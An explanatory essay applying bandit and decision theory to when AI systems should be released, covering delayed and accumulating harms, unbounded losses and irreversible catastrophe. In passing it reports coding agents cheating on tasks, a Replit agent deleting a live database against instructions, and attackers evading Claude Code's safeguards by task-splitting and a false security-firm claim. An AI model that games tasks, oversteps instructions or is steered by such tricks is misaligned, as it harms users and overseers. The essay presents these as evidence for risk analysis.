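A model's payoff depends on its weights and on who uses it, with what tools and for what purpose. People keep finding new ways to prompt models, which can change the payoff. Vaid's lone coding agents cheated 6% of the time, but far more often when a particular sentence was added to the prompt. A test without that sentence would have measured the cheating rate accurately only until somebody added it.

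Wider use brings in different people as well as more of them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 testers would include fewer than one such person on average, while the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had then would include about 560,000. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused any of these episodes. But a reply that is harmless to most people may be dangerous to someone who is losing touch with reality, and a small trial would probably miss the danger.

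Attackers adapt too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in attacks on about thirty organisations. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by splitting the operation into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security firm. Once a trick like this works, the safeguards are less effective than they were when tested, until the developer finds a way to counter it.

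Finally, people come to depend on a system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many users objected that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe one way reliance could build up. A person keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that others can't be trusted. The assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers increasingly tailored reassurance, though each reply is acceptable on its own. They present this as a possibility to investigate, and also cite research in which AI companions made people feel less lonely, at least for the moment.

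Dependence matters to the bandit argument because it makes withdrawing the system harmful. If withdrawal causes a loss of w in the earlier ten-period example, trying the system is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × (1 + w), which is negative if w exceeds about 5.7.

### Arms that change while nobody pulls them

In an ordinary bandit problem, an arm doesn't change while nobody pulls it, so a chooser who has good reason to prefer the safe option today will have the same reason tomorrow. Whittle dropped this assumption in 1988 and called the result a *restless bandit*. Each arm is in one of several states, which determine its payoff, and it moves between them with known probabilities that depend on whether the chooser is using the arm (Niño-Mora, 2023, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*).

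Restlessness can make waiting worthwhile. Suppose a system skilled at finding software flaws has a 0.6 chance of being bad. There are ten periods, and a good system gains 1 for each period remaining when it is released. A bad one would cause a one-off loss of 10 if released now, but that loss halves with each period of delay because software makers are fixing old flaws.

| Periods waited | Loss if the system is bad | Expected value of release |
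|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 2.03 |

The developer should refuse to release the system today but release it after three periods, even though nobody will have learned anything more about it. If the loss grows while the system is unreleased, perhaps because attackers are building better tools of their own, waiting only makes things worse.

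A chooser also needs to check unused arms from time to time if they can improve. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, finds that these checks are still needed even when payoffs have little noise and very few pulls are enough to measure an arm. By the same logic, a developer that shelved a system a year ago on good evidence may need to test it again.

Exact solutions to restless problems are hard to compute. Twenty arms with ten states each have 10²⁰ possible combinations of states. Gittins avoided working through every combination by scoring each arm separately, but that no longer guarantees the best policy once resting arms can change. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the general problem is *PSPACE-hard*, even when every arm changes in a perfectly predictable way. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate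 amount of memory and unlimited time. *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (2017) states that guaranteeing a policy within any useful factor of the best one is generally just as hard.

Whittle proposed a practical substitute. An arm's *Whittle index* is the subsidy for resting it that would make resting it and using it equally attractive, and the chooser always picks the arms with the highest indices. For arms that don't change while resting, this is the same as the Gittins index. For restless arms, picking by index is only a rule of thumb, and some of these arms have no well-defined index. Whittle conjectured, however, that the rule comes close to the best policy when there are very many arms.

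The main obstacle for AI is probably a lack of data rather than computation. A developer who compares one system with the safe option, and distinguishes only a few states of the world, could solve the problem exactly on a laptop. But the developer would first have to know how quickly attackers learn to exploit a released model, how quickly defences improve while the model is withheld, and what the model is worth in each resulting situation. Nobody has a long series of comparable releases from which to estimate these quantities.

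### The price of limited change

Besbes and colleagues assume that the chooser knows much less, only a limit on how much payoffs can change in total. For each round, they take the largest change in any arm's average payoff, add these changes up, and assume that the sum stays within a *variation budget*, V. The changes can be gradual or sudden. Besbes and colleagues measure regret against an ideal chooser who always takes the best arm at that moment.

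With K arms and T rounds, even the best policy has a worst-case regret that grows as

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

If payoffs are stationary, regret can grow as slowly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. If payoffs can change by a total of up to 1 over those rounds, regret grows as T^(2/3) instead. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, so allowing this change makes regret roughly ten times as large, ignoring constants.

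The proof uses a hard case in which the million rounds are divided into 100 batches of 10,000, and in each batch one randomly chosen arm is better than the others by 0.01. This gap is about the size of the noise in an average of 10,000 outcomes, so the chooser can't reliably find the better arm before the batch ends. The chooser loses about 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 in each batch and 10,000 in all, even though payoffs change by only 0.01 × 100 = 1 in total.

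With a fixed budget, regret per round still falls towards zero as experience accumulates. But if the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does the worst-case total regret, which means that worst-case regret per round doesn't fall towards zero.

To use this result for AI, payoffs would have to lie between fixed limits. Someone would also have to estimate V, because the policy that Besbes and colleagues recommend discards everything it has learned at intervals that depend on V. Vaid's added sentence raised cheating by 38 percentage points. If the payoff is the share of honest runs, three changes of that size would exceed a budget of V = 1, and nobody knows how many such sentences people will find.

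### Harm that may already be on its way

The methods above assume the chooser sees each payoff as soon as it arises. In the ten-period example, suppose a bad system does harm for D periods before anyone notices. Trying a system that might be bad is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × D, which is positive if detection takes six periods but negative if it takes seven. If the harm surfaces only after the developer has replaced the system anyway, the option to withdraw is worth nothing.

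Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a planner who pushes some quantity, such as carbon emissions or infections, to levels that nobody has tried. Crossing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe, which arrives after a random delay, and the planner can't observe the trigger. They compare this to skating on thin ice, where the first crack is the trigger and the skater can turn back until the ice breaks. In their model, however, the skater can't hear the crack.

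They define the *legacy* of the past as the probability that past experiments have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has arrived yet. Suppose a single release has a prior probability h of having set off serious harm, and that the delay before the harm appears is exponentially distributed with an average of m years. After t years without trouble, the legacy is

h e^(−t/m) / (1 − h + h e^(−t/m)).

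The numerator is the chance that the harm is real and still hidden, and the denominator is that chance plus the chance that there is no harm.

If the prior probability of serious harm is 20% and the average delay is five years, a year without harm lowers the probability only to about 17%. If the average delay is three months, the same year lowers it to less than 0.5%. With the five-year delay, a developer would have to wait 16 years without harm for the probability to fall below 1%. Seventy-five days without harm, the time between the launch of GPT-6 Astra and the system card for GPT-6.2, would lower it from 20% to 19.4%.

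Liski and Salanié chose the exponential form because it keeps the mathematics manageable. This form implies that a hidden harm has the same chance of surfacing in the next month, however long it has already stayed hidden. If the harm needs at least two years to develop, the probability would still be 20% after a year in which no harm surfaced.

The risk left by past releases also depends on how quickly they followed one another. Suppose a developer has just made its tenth release, each release had an independent 5% chance of setting off a harm that takes five years on average to appear, and no harm has appeared so far. If the releases came a year apart, the probability that at least one harm is still to come from them is about 22%. If they came a month apart, it is 38%, close to the 40% one would estimate without knowing that no harm had appeared.

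The planner's best response to a legacy depends on two levels: the level at which to stop exploring if nothing is on its way, and the level to aim for if catastrophe is certain to come. When pulling back does little to limit the damage, the level for certain catastrophe is higher. A larger legacy then makes the planner bolder, because it is better to enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this behavior fatalism, and show that it is rational in their model.

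When pulling back substantially limits the damage, the order reverses and a larger legacy calls for more caution. The planner may then retreat at first and advance again later, because each year without a catastrophe makes a hidden one less likely. Eventually the planner returns to the highest level already tried, or goes on to the level at which exploration should stop if that is higher. Experimentation can therefore stop and resume even though the planner's values haven't changed and the only new information is that no catastrophe has occurred.

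Liski and Salanié apply their model to pandemics and climate change. For AI, the untried level might be the capability of the systems in use, or the extent to which essential services rely on them. A government could then reasonably ask for a pause after a rapid run of releases even if no harm had appeared, and lift it later even if nothing had been fixed. But the pause has to be long compared with the delay before harm appears. If that delay averages five years, six months without harm lower a 20% probability that harm is on its way only to about 18%. Cutting back also helps with some harms more than others. If hospitals rely less on an AI system, its later failure does less damage there, but withdrawing a model does little about a copy that someone has already stolen.

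### Small harms that add up

A delayed catastrophe in this model still has an identifiable cause, the experiment that crossed the threshold. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an *accumulative* path to catastrophe that has no such cause. Many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger, which a healthier society would have survived, causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with the *decisive* view, in which an extremely capable AI system causes disaster in one abrupt event.

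Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, cheap connected devices have given attackers a way into critical systems, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then blackouts spread, already unstable financial markets crash, and people riot. Efforts to restore order fail because nobody trusts official information. Governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Kasirzadeh gives no probability for this scenario, though she sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative view less likely than the decisive one.

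A toy model shows how harm that builds up can mislead a chooser who credits each payoff to the latest pull. Suppose society starts with a resilience of 100, each release uses up 3, and shocks of size 50 occasionally occur. After 16 releases, resilience is 52 and society would survive a shock. After 17 it is 49, and society would collapse. The chooser would have recorded 16 successes and would then blame the seventeenth release, even though it did no more damage than the first, or perhaps blame the shock, which might arrive in a month with no release.

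Dependence on a few suppliers could make the shock larger. *Expert Assessment* (2025) warns that whole sectors may come to rely on the same or similar models and so share a single point of failure.

The record so far gives some reason to doubt this story. OpenAI caught the problems with its long-running model and with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had access to either model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, as those of earlier technologies did, and recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. If they are right, society has a long time to notice and correct problems.

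However, quick corrections are weak evidence about slow harms, because the harms known at any given date are mostly those that surface fast. Suppose that nine in ten serious harms take an average of three months to appear and the rest take an average of five years. If the prior probability of serious harm is 20%, a clean year lowers it to about 2.4%, so a clean record is still substantial evidence of safety. But slow harms now make up 83% of the remaining risk, compared with 10% at the start, and a few more clean months will do little to reduce it.

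Slow harms are also harder to recognise. Li and colleagues give three reasons. First, there may be no single moment that attracts attention. Second, a person who becomes isolated while using an assistant may have turned to it because of the isolation. Third, researchers have to decide which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average over all users can hide a group that is doing badly. These difficulties don't show that slow harms exist, and people who change after using AI may have changed for the better. But they make the absence of a recorded harm less informative for slow harms than for a leaked password or a deleted file.

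Jedlička (2026) raises a stronger objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that Kasirzadeh's scenario, like the similar one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), includes only feedback that makes things worse, and leaves out the meaningful opposition found in real societies, where people organise, protest, pass laws and abandon technologies they dislike. Kasirzadeh's diagram does allow for temporary recoveries, but on a path that keeps getting worse. Her example of COVID-19 shows how quickly a local crisis can become global, but most societies came through the pandemic, which is some evidence for Jedlička's argument.

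The toy model changes a great deal if society can repair damage. Suppose there is one release per period, and society repairs a tenth of the outstanding damage each period. The damage then levels off at 30, where repairs of 3 match the 3 that each new release adds. Resilience never falls below 70, so society can survive a shock of 50 at any time. But if developers release twice as often, the damage rises towards 60 and passes 50 in the eighteenth period, after which the same shock is fatal. Whether small harms accumulate therefore depends on the pace of release relative to the pace of repair. Repair also costs money. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, favours resilience over drastic restrictions but acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

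## Bounded losses: when later gains can repay a bad trial

Society can accept some harm from a new system if later benefits outweigh it. Under the earlier formula, trying a system is worthwhile when p, the chance that it is bad, is less than gN / (gN + c). Suppose the gain per period, g, is 1 and the loss from a bad system, c, is 1,000. The threshold for p is then about 1% over ten periods (N = 10) and about 91% over 10,000 periods.

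The same condition gives the horizon that a trial needs:

N > (c/g) × p/(1 − p).

If the loss from a catastrophe is fixed and its probability p is less than 1, later gains can outweigh it over a long enough horizon. The loss isn't fixed if the catastrophe also destroys those later gains, because a longer horizon then means there is more to lose.

Bandit algorithms rely on the same reasoning. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a thousand exploratory pulls add at most 1,000 to total regret, or 0.001 per round over a million rounds. The optimistic rule of 2002 can therefore begin by playing every arm once, as *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes, without first checking how bad an arm might be. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) gives the rule's guarantee of logarithmic regret, which covers only payoffs between 0 and 1 and allows extra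 regret equal to that of slightly more than four pulls of each inferior arm.

The rule can handle a wider range of payoffs if the chooser first divides them all by the range, R. But this also divides the gap between two arms by R, which makes the logarithmic term in the regret R times as large. Converting the regret back to the original units multiplies that term by R again. The term therefore grows with R², so it is a million times as large with a range of 1,000 as with a range of 1.

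### Rewards with no lower limit

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study what happens when losses have no limit. In each of T rounds, an agent receives an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, which means following a policy it already has. Committing can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. Because of bandit feedback, the agent learns nothing when it abstains.

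Each input is a point in space. The origin is the most familiar input, where committing has a positive payoff, and inputs farther from it are less familiar. The expected payoff from committing can change by at most L per unit of distance, an assumption called Lipschitz continuity. If L is 2, committing to an input three units from the origin can't lose more than 6 on average. This limit grows with distance, so no single limit covers all inputs.

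Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If one action has unlimited gains, another has unlimited losses, and nothing distinguishes them in advance, an agent can only guess. Liaw and Plaut call this the "Heaven or Hell problem".

Their first theorem concerns algorithms that always commit in the first round. Suppose the payoff from committing is 1 minus L times the distance. Abstaining has a payoff of 0, so the expected regret in the first round is at least L times the expected distance, minus 1. If the expected distance is infinite, so is the expected regret.

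An expected distance can be infinite even though every possible distance is finite. Suppose the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. If L is 1, the first commitment usually loses 1 or 3, but in rare cases it loses millions. No number of later rounds, each worth at most 1, can make up for this on average. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds before the first blind commitment doesn't help.

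The second theorem shows that caution can fail too. Suppose every input is at distance T, the length of the horizon, so inputs are stranger when the horizon is longer. A fair coin flip selects one of two worlds that both fit the assumptions. Committing always earns a reward of 1 in the good world and 1 − LT in the bad one. An agent that never commits earns T less than the best policy in the good world, so its expected regret is T/2. The first time an agent commits, it has no information about which world it is in, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. With L = 1 and T = 100, these figures are 50 and 49.5. Both grow linearly with the horizon, so no algorithm can guarantee that regret per round falls towards zero.

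### Exploring only where mistakes are affordable

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut offer an algorithm that explores cautiously. It always abstains outside a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin. It divides the region into small cubes and commits to inputs in each cube until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful, then abstains in that cube permanently. When T is 500,000 rounds, the radius is about 13, so no commitment can lose much more than 13L on average. In effect, the algorithm restores the limit on losses by not exploring where a mistake might be too large to recover from.

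The regret this algorithm can incur has two parts. One comes from learning inside the region and grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. The other comes from missed opportunities outside the region. If inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, total regret per round eventually falls towards zero.

Liaw and Plaut tested the cautious algorithm in simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds, comparing it with always committing, always abstaining, and a version of the optimistic rule. When committing always had a payoff of 1, the optimistic rule and the cautious algorithm both did well. When the payoff was 1 minus the distance, the optimistic rule's success depended on how often extreme inputs appeared. It still succeeded with inputs from a normal distribution, whose largest value in 500,000 draws is typically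 about 11. It did terribly with inputs from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often, while the cautious algorithm succeeded. The largest of 500,000 Cauchy inputs is typically in the hundreds of thousands, and an agent that committed on that input would usually lose more than it could gain in all the other rounds.

The algorithm also misses gains by being cautious. About 5% of the Cauchy inputs fall outside the trusted region, so at the longest horizon it abstains on roughly 24,000 inputs, even when committing is always beneficial.

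### How well the model fits AI deployment

Liaw and Plaut's agent makes a separate choice for each input, which is closer to an AI system accepting or declining a request than to a company deciding on a release. Some of their assumptions are reasonable for AI, since a developer usually knows of some uses in which a system does well, and the system can often decline a request. But an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may have no safe way to stop. The model also limits gains but not losses, and someone who expects AI to cure major diseases would object to that.

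The smoothness assumption is more doubtful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, in ways not meant to trick the models being tested. They estimated how often several open models would give a harmful answer. For a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but one rewording with much the same meaning raised it to 19%. This was the worst of 25 rewordings, and the models were fairly small, but a system that behaves this way is not smooth in any useful sense. A large enough L would accommodate the jump, but the algorithm's guarantee gets weaker as L grows.

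The regret bound also gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. Over a million rounds, the learning part of the bound is about 10,000 with one dimension, 316,000 with ten and 873,000 with 100, before constants and logarithmic factors that make it larger. Requests to a language model surely differ in more than ten ways that matter. The guarantee also assumes that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution, but attackers choose theirs deliberately. Finally, the algorithm must be given L and the amount of noise in advance.

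An agent that doesn't recognise an input could also ask a person. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study this option in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They use a stricter measure of success, the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so good rounds can't compensate for a disaster. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Plaut and his colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For a system with hundreds of millions of users, answering those questions could require a very large staff.

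### Why rare disasters make testing expensive

Large losses also make it harder to find out which arm is best. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post that sets out an idea of the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, imagines a learner that can test K arms before deploying one. Each arm earns a reward of at most b but carries some risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs 1/τ, where τ is a very small tolerance for risk. With a standard method, the number of tests grows as

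K (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ) / ε²,

where ε is how far the chosen arm may fall short of the best and δ is the chance of failing to find one that good. The square appears because the error in an average of N outcomes is roughly their range divided by √N, so a range ten times as wide requires 100 times as many tests.

Most of those tests are wasted, because ordinary inputs almost never lead to catastrophe. The post suggests testing on suspected danger cases instead, and adjusting for how often each would arise in ordinary use. The suspicions needn't be accurate, but they must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that the testers' guess gives every truly dangerous input at least 1/a of the weight it deserves, for some known number a. The learner can then cap the penalty for catastrophe at a(b + ε). The cap does no harm because the post assumes that at least one arm is free of risk, and any arm risky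 enough for the cap to matter would already score worse than that one. The number of tests now grows as

K (b + a(b + ε))² × ln(1/δ) / ε².

With b = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 100 and a catastrophic loss of one million, this requires about 80 million times fewer tests. In the comments, Taylor noted that the square of a is almost certainly unnecessary, and that the main idea is to make the number of tests depend on a instead of 1/τ.

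If the testers give no weight to the real danger, however, no number of tests will find it. The post concedes that a guess with a grain of truth for every arm may be very hard to produce. It also assumes that catastrophes during testing are harmless, because they happen in simulation or because people evaluate the proposed action without carrying it out. Paul Christiano's *learning with catastrophes* makes the same assumption, with no penalty for catastrophes during a separate training phase. This assumption fails if a system can escape its test environment, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that the danger is real.

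Angell and colleagues apply a similar idea. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results. If the altered model gives an answer 100 times as often as the original would, that answer counts for a hundredth as much. The method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

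A brief trial of Llama-3.1-8B would have made it look far safer than it would be in wide release. When the model gave its single most predictable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 tries at each request, 74% had produced at least one.

Developers can also extrapolate from tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the chance of a bad answer to the most dangerous query in a batch rises predictably as the batch grows. When they used 900 queries to forecast this chance for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten. The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of query after release as in testing, so it is better suited to a larger number of users than to new kinds of user. Both methods estimate how often a system will do something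 harmful, but to apply the threshold formula, a developer also needs to know how large the loss would be.

### A trap that looks like the better arm

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests how much depends on estimating the risk correctly. Its "trap bandit" has two arms, one that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and one with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In safe worlds, the agent only has to learn which arm pays more often. In risky worlds, that arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 on each pull. The reported regrets imply that this chance was 1% and that each run lasted 100 pulls.

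Ordinary Bayesian agents started with an estimate of the probability that the world was risky, and this estimate was sometimes badly wrong. Those in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected payoff. An *infra-Bayesian* agent considered both kinds of world possible without assigning them probabilities, and chose the arm with the best worst-case expected payoff.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
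|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |

Expected payoffs explain most of this. Compared with the other arm, the better-looking arm gains an average of 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses an average of 9.6 in a risky one, so the two arms have equal expected payoffs when the chance of a risky world is 4%. A Bayesian who starts by putting that chance at 1% therefore keeps pulling the better-looking arm, and each pull without a catastrophe makes it look safer, until the loss of 1,000 shows that it isn't. Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being best, hardly helped, and catastrophes occurred in 64.5% of runs.

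The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as the Bayesian agent with the right prior, without needing that prior itself. But in mostly safe worlds it had almost the maximum possible regret, because it avoided the better arm nearly every time. Its designers had also told it exactly what a trap would look like, so the experiment doesn't test how it handles dangers that nobody has thought of.

Even here, taking the risk would be worthwhile over a longer horizon. An agent that pulls the trapped arm until the first catastrophe loses about 960 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 per pull in a safe one. If 99% of worlds are risky, this policy still yields a net gain on average in runs longer than about 240,000 pulls.

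### Finite losses that are still too large

A natural objection to Liaw and Plaut's first theorem is that every real loss is finite, and expected regret is infinite only because the model allows inputs at any distance. Liaw and Plaut partly concede the point. In their model, any loss is irreparable only for a fixed horizon, and gains over a long enough horizon would repay it.

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. Martin Weitzman argued that we can't always use prior knowledge to set a narrow enough bound on possible damage, and that we can learn little about extreme outcomes from finite data. He concluded that this uncertainty could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) replied that the expected loss is indefinitely large only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet.

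Whether a limit on losses solves the problem depends on how quickly larger losses become rarer. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than s is 1/s. Without a limit, the expected loss is infinite, but with a limit of a million it is only about 15, and with a limit of a trillion about 29. In this case, a limit solves the problem, and its exact size hardly matters. If the chance is instead 1/√s, the same limits give expected losses of about 2,000 and 2 million. Past experience may not show whether either pattern continues up to a trillion. Even in the second case, a record of 1,000 losses has only about a 3% chance of including one above a billion.

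Even when the possible loss is finite, a good system may have to stay useful for an unrealistically long time to make up for it. If a bad system would do as much harm as a good one does good in 10,000 years, and the chance of a bad system is 10%, a trial is worthwhile only if a good system stays useful for more than 1,100 years. Even if the chance is one in 10,000, a good system would need to stay useful for about a year, and many current models are obsolete within months.

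The general guarantees have the same weakness. Slivkins's textbook, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), gives a regret bound that grows as √(KT) for K arms and T rounds when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, it takes about 200 rounds with two arms to guarantee an average regret below 0.1 per round. If payoffs range from −1,000 to 1, it takes about 200 million. Anthropic and OpenAI together released one flagship every 19 days in 2026. At that pace, 200 million releases would take about ten million years.

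But if each pull is a single use, 200 million pulls can take less than a day. So bandit reasoning is much more convincing for mistakes that affect only one use, such as a bad answer that wastes someone's afternoon, than for harms that a whole release might cause. Whether the damage stays within one use depends partly on what the system can access. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

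They also point out that safety-critical industries set explicit limits on the severity and frequency of failures. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI developers can limit severity too, by restricting an agent's permissions or keeping backups. If such measures cut the loss in the opening example from 1,000 to 10, the threshold over ten periods rises from about 1% to 50%, without a longer horizon.

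## Catastrophes that end the sequence of choices

In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo on Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused many deaths, though the exact number is in dispute, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, as Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*. Physicists were able to find the error afterwards and correct their calculations, which nobody could do after an absorbing catastrophe.

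Even a small mistake can be absorbing. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes how NASA lost its Viking 1 lander after six years on Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent the lander a software update to protect its battery, and the update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then no longer receive updates, including one that would have undone the mistake. For humanity, extinction would be absorbing, and so would a permanent loss of control to AI systems, even if everyone survived.

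### Why patience no longer favours a trial

In the opening example, the safe option paid 0 per period. This simplification did no harm while a bad system could lose only a fixed amount, but if a bad system can end everything, the value of what already exists matters. Suppose existing life is worth w = 10 per period, a good system adds g = 1, and a bad system ends everything at once. Over N periods, not trying is worth wN and trying is worth (1 − p)(w + g)N. Trying is better when

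p < g / (g + w).

The threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, compared with 91% in the original example. The old formula, gN / (gN + c), gives the same answer if c is wN, because the catastrophe now destroys N periods of existing life. The number of periods then cancels out. A discount factor cancels in the same way, so a patient chooser has no more reason to try the system than an impatient one.

The trial also loses its value as a source of information, because no later choice depends on what it reveals. If the system is bad, nobody is left to withdraw it, and if it is good, it stays in use as planned. In the opening example, by contrast, the option to withdraw a bad system was worth 5.4, more than the trial as a whole.

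The 9% threshold depends on how large the gain is relative to the value that already exists. If a good system would double the value of life, g is also 10 and the threshold is 50%. If it would add only a thousandth of that value, the threshold is about 0.1%. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to take the risk if they expect different gains.

A good system might also protect people from other dangers, in which case the horizon matters again. Suppose civilisation has a 1% chance of ending in each period without AI, so it lasts 100 periods on average and is worth 1,000. If a good system adds 1 per period and halves this risk, civilisation lasts 200 periods on average and is worth 2,200. Trying is then better whenever p is below about 55%. This is probably the best argument against the 9% figure, but it needs evidence that the system would actually reduce other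 risks. It also compares trying now only with never trying.

Most bad systems would not end the sequence of choices. Suppose a bad system ends it with probability h, and otherwise causes a loss of 1 before the developer withdraws the system. Over a long horizon, the temporary loss becomes negligible and the threshold approaches g / (g + hw). This limit is 91% if h is 1%, and 50% if h is 10%. A developer therefore needs to estimate both how likely the system is to be bad and how likely a bad system is to end the sequence.

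### A planner who doesn't know whether a technology is dangerous

People might also use a dangerous technology for a long time before anything goes wrong. *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) models this case. The world is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. In each period, a new generation decides whether to use the technology, and gains s if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The technology never causes a catastrophe in a good world, but in a bad world each use causes one with probability L, and each of the two generations then alive loses 1. Pitsuwan assumes that L is greater than s, so everyone stops using the technology once a catastrophe has shown that the world is bad.

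Each use without a catastrophe is good news. By Bayes' rule, it changes the probability of a bad world from p to

p(1 − L) / (1 − pL).

If p is 60% and L is 0.2, one quiet use lowers p to about 55%, and ten lower it to about 14%.

Pitsuwan then considers a social planner who adds up the payoffs of all generations with a discount factor of d. The planner only needs to compare two plans, using the technology until a catastrophe occurs or never using it. Once the planner starts using it, quiet periods make the planner more confident, so there is no reason to stop before a catastrophe. A planner who declines at first learns nothing that would change that decision.

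In a good world, using the technology forever is worth s/(1 − d). In a bad world, each period of use is worth s − 2L on average, and the next period of use arrives only if there has been no catastrophe, so the total is (s − 2L)/(1 − d(1 − L)). Weighting these two totals by their probabilities and setting the sum to zero gives the highest p at which the planner would use the technology:

(s/L) × (dL + 1 − d) / (ds + 2(1 − d)).

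This formula is for temporary harm, which lasts one period. If the harm is irreversible, every later generation also suffers it, and a catastrophe costs 2/(1 − d) instead of 2. The threshold becomes

(s/L) × (dL + 1 − d) / (ds + 2).

With s = 0.1 and L = 0.2, the thresholds are as follows.

| Discount factor (d) | Threshold for temporary harm | Threshold for irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 25% | 25% |
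| 0.5 | 29% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 6.7% |
| 0.95 | 62% | 5.7% |
| 0.99 | 87% | 5.0% |
| Close to 1 | 100% | 4.8% |

A planner who cares only about the present treats temporary and irreversible harm the same. As planners become more patient, they tolerate more temporary harm but less irreversible harm.

With a discount factor d of 0.95, the technology is worth 2 in a good world. In a bad world, it is worth −1.25 if the harm is temporary, because the planner stops after one catastrophe, and about −33 if the harm is irreversible. As d approaches 1, the gains in a good world grow without limit while the temporary loss stays small, so a very patient planner would accept almost any risk of a bad world to find out which world it is in. But irreversible losses grow as fast as the gains, so the threshold approaches s/(s + 2).

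This limit is the earlier formula, g/(g + w), with a gain of s and a loss of 2 in every period, so it does not depend on L. A very patient planner cares that a bad world will end in catastrophe, but hardly cares whether that takes five periods or fifty.

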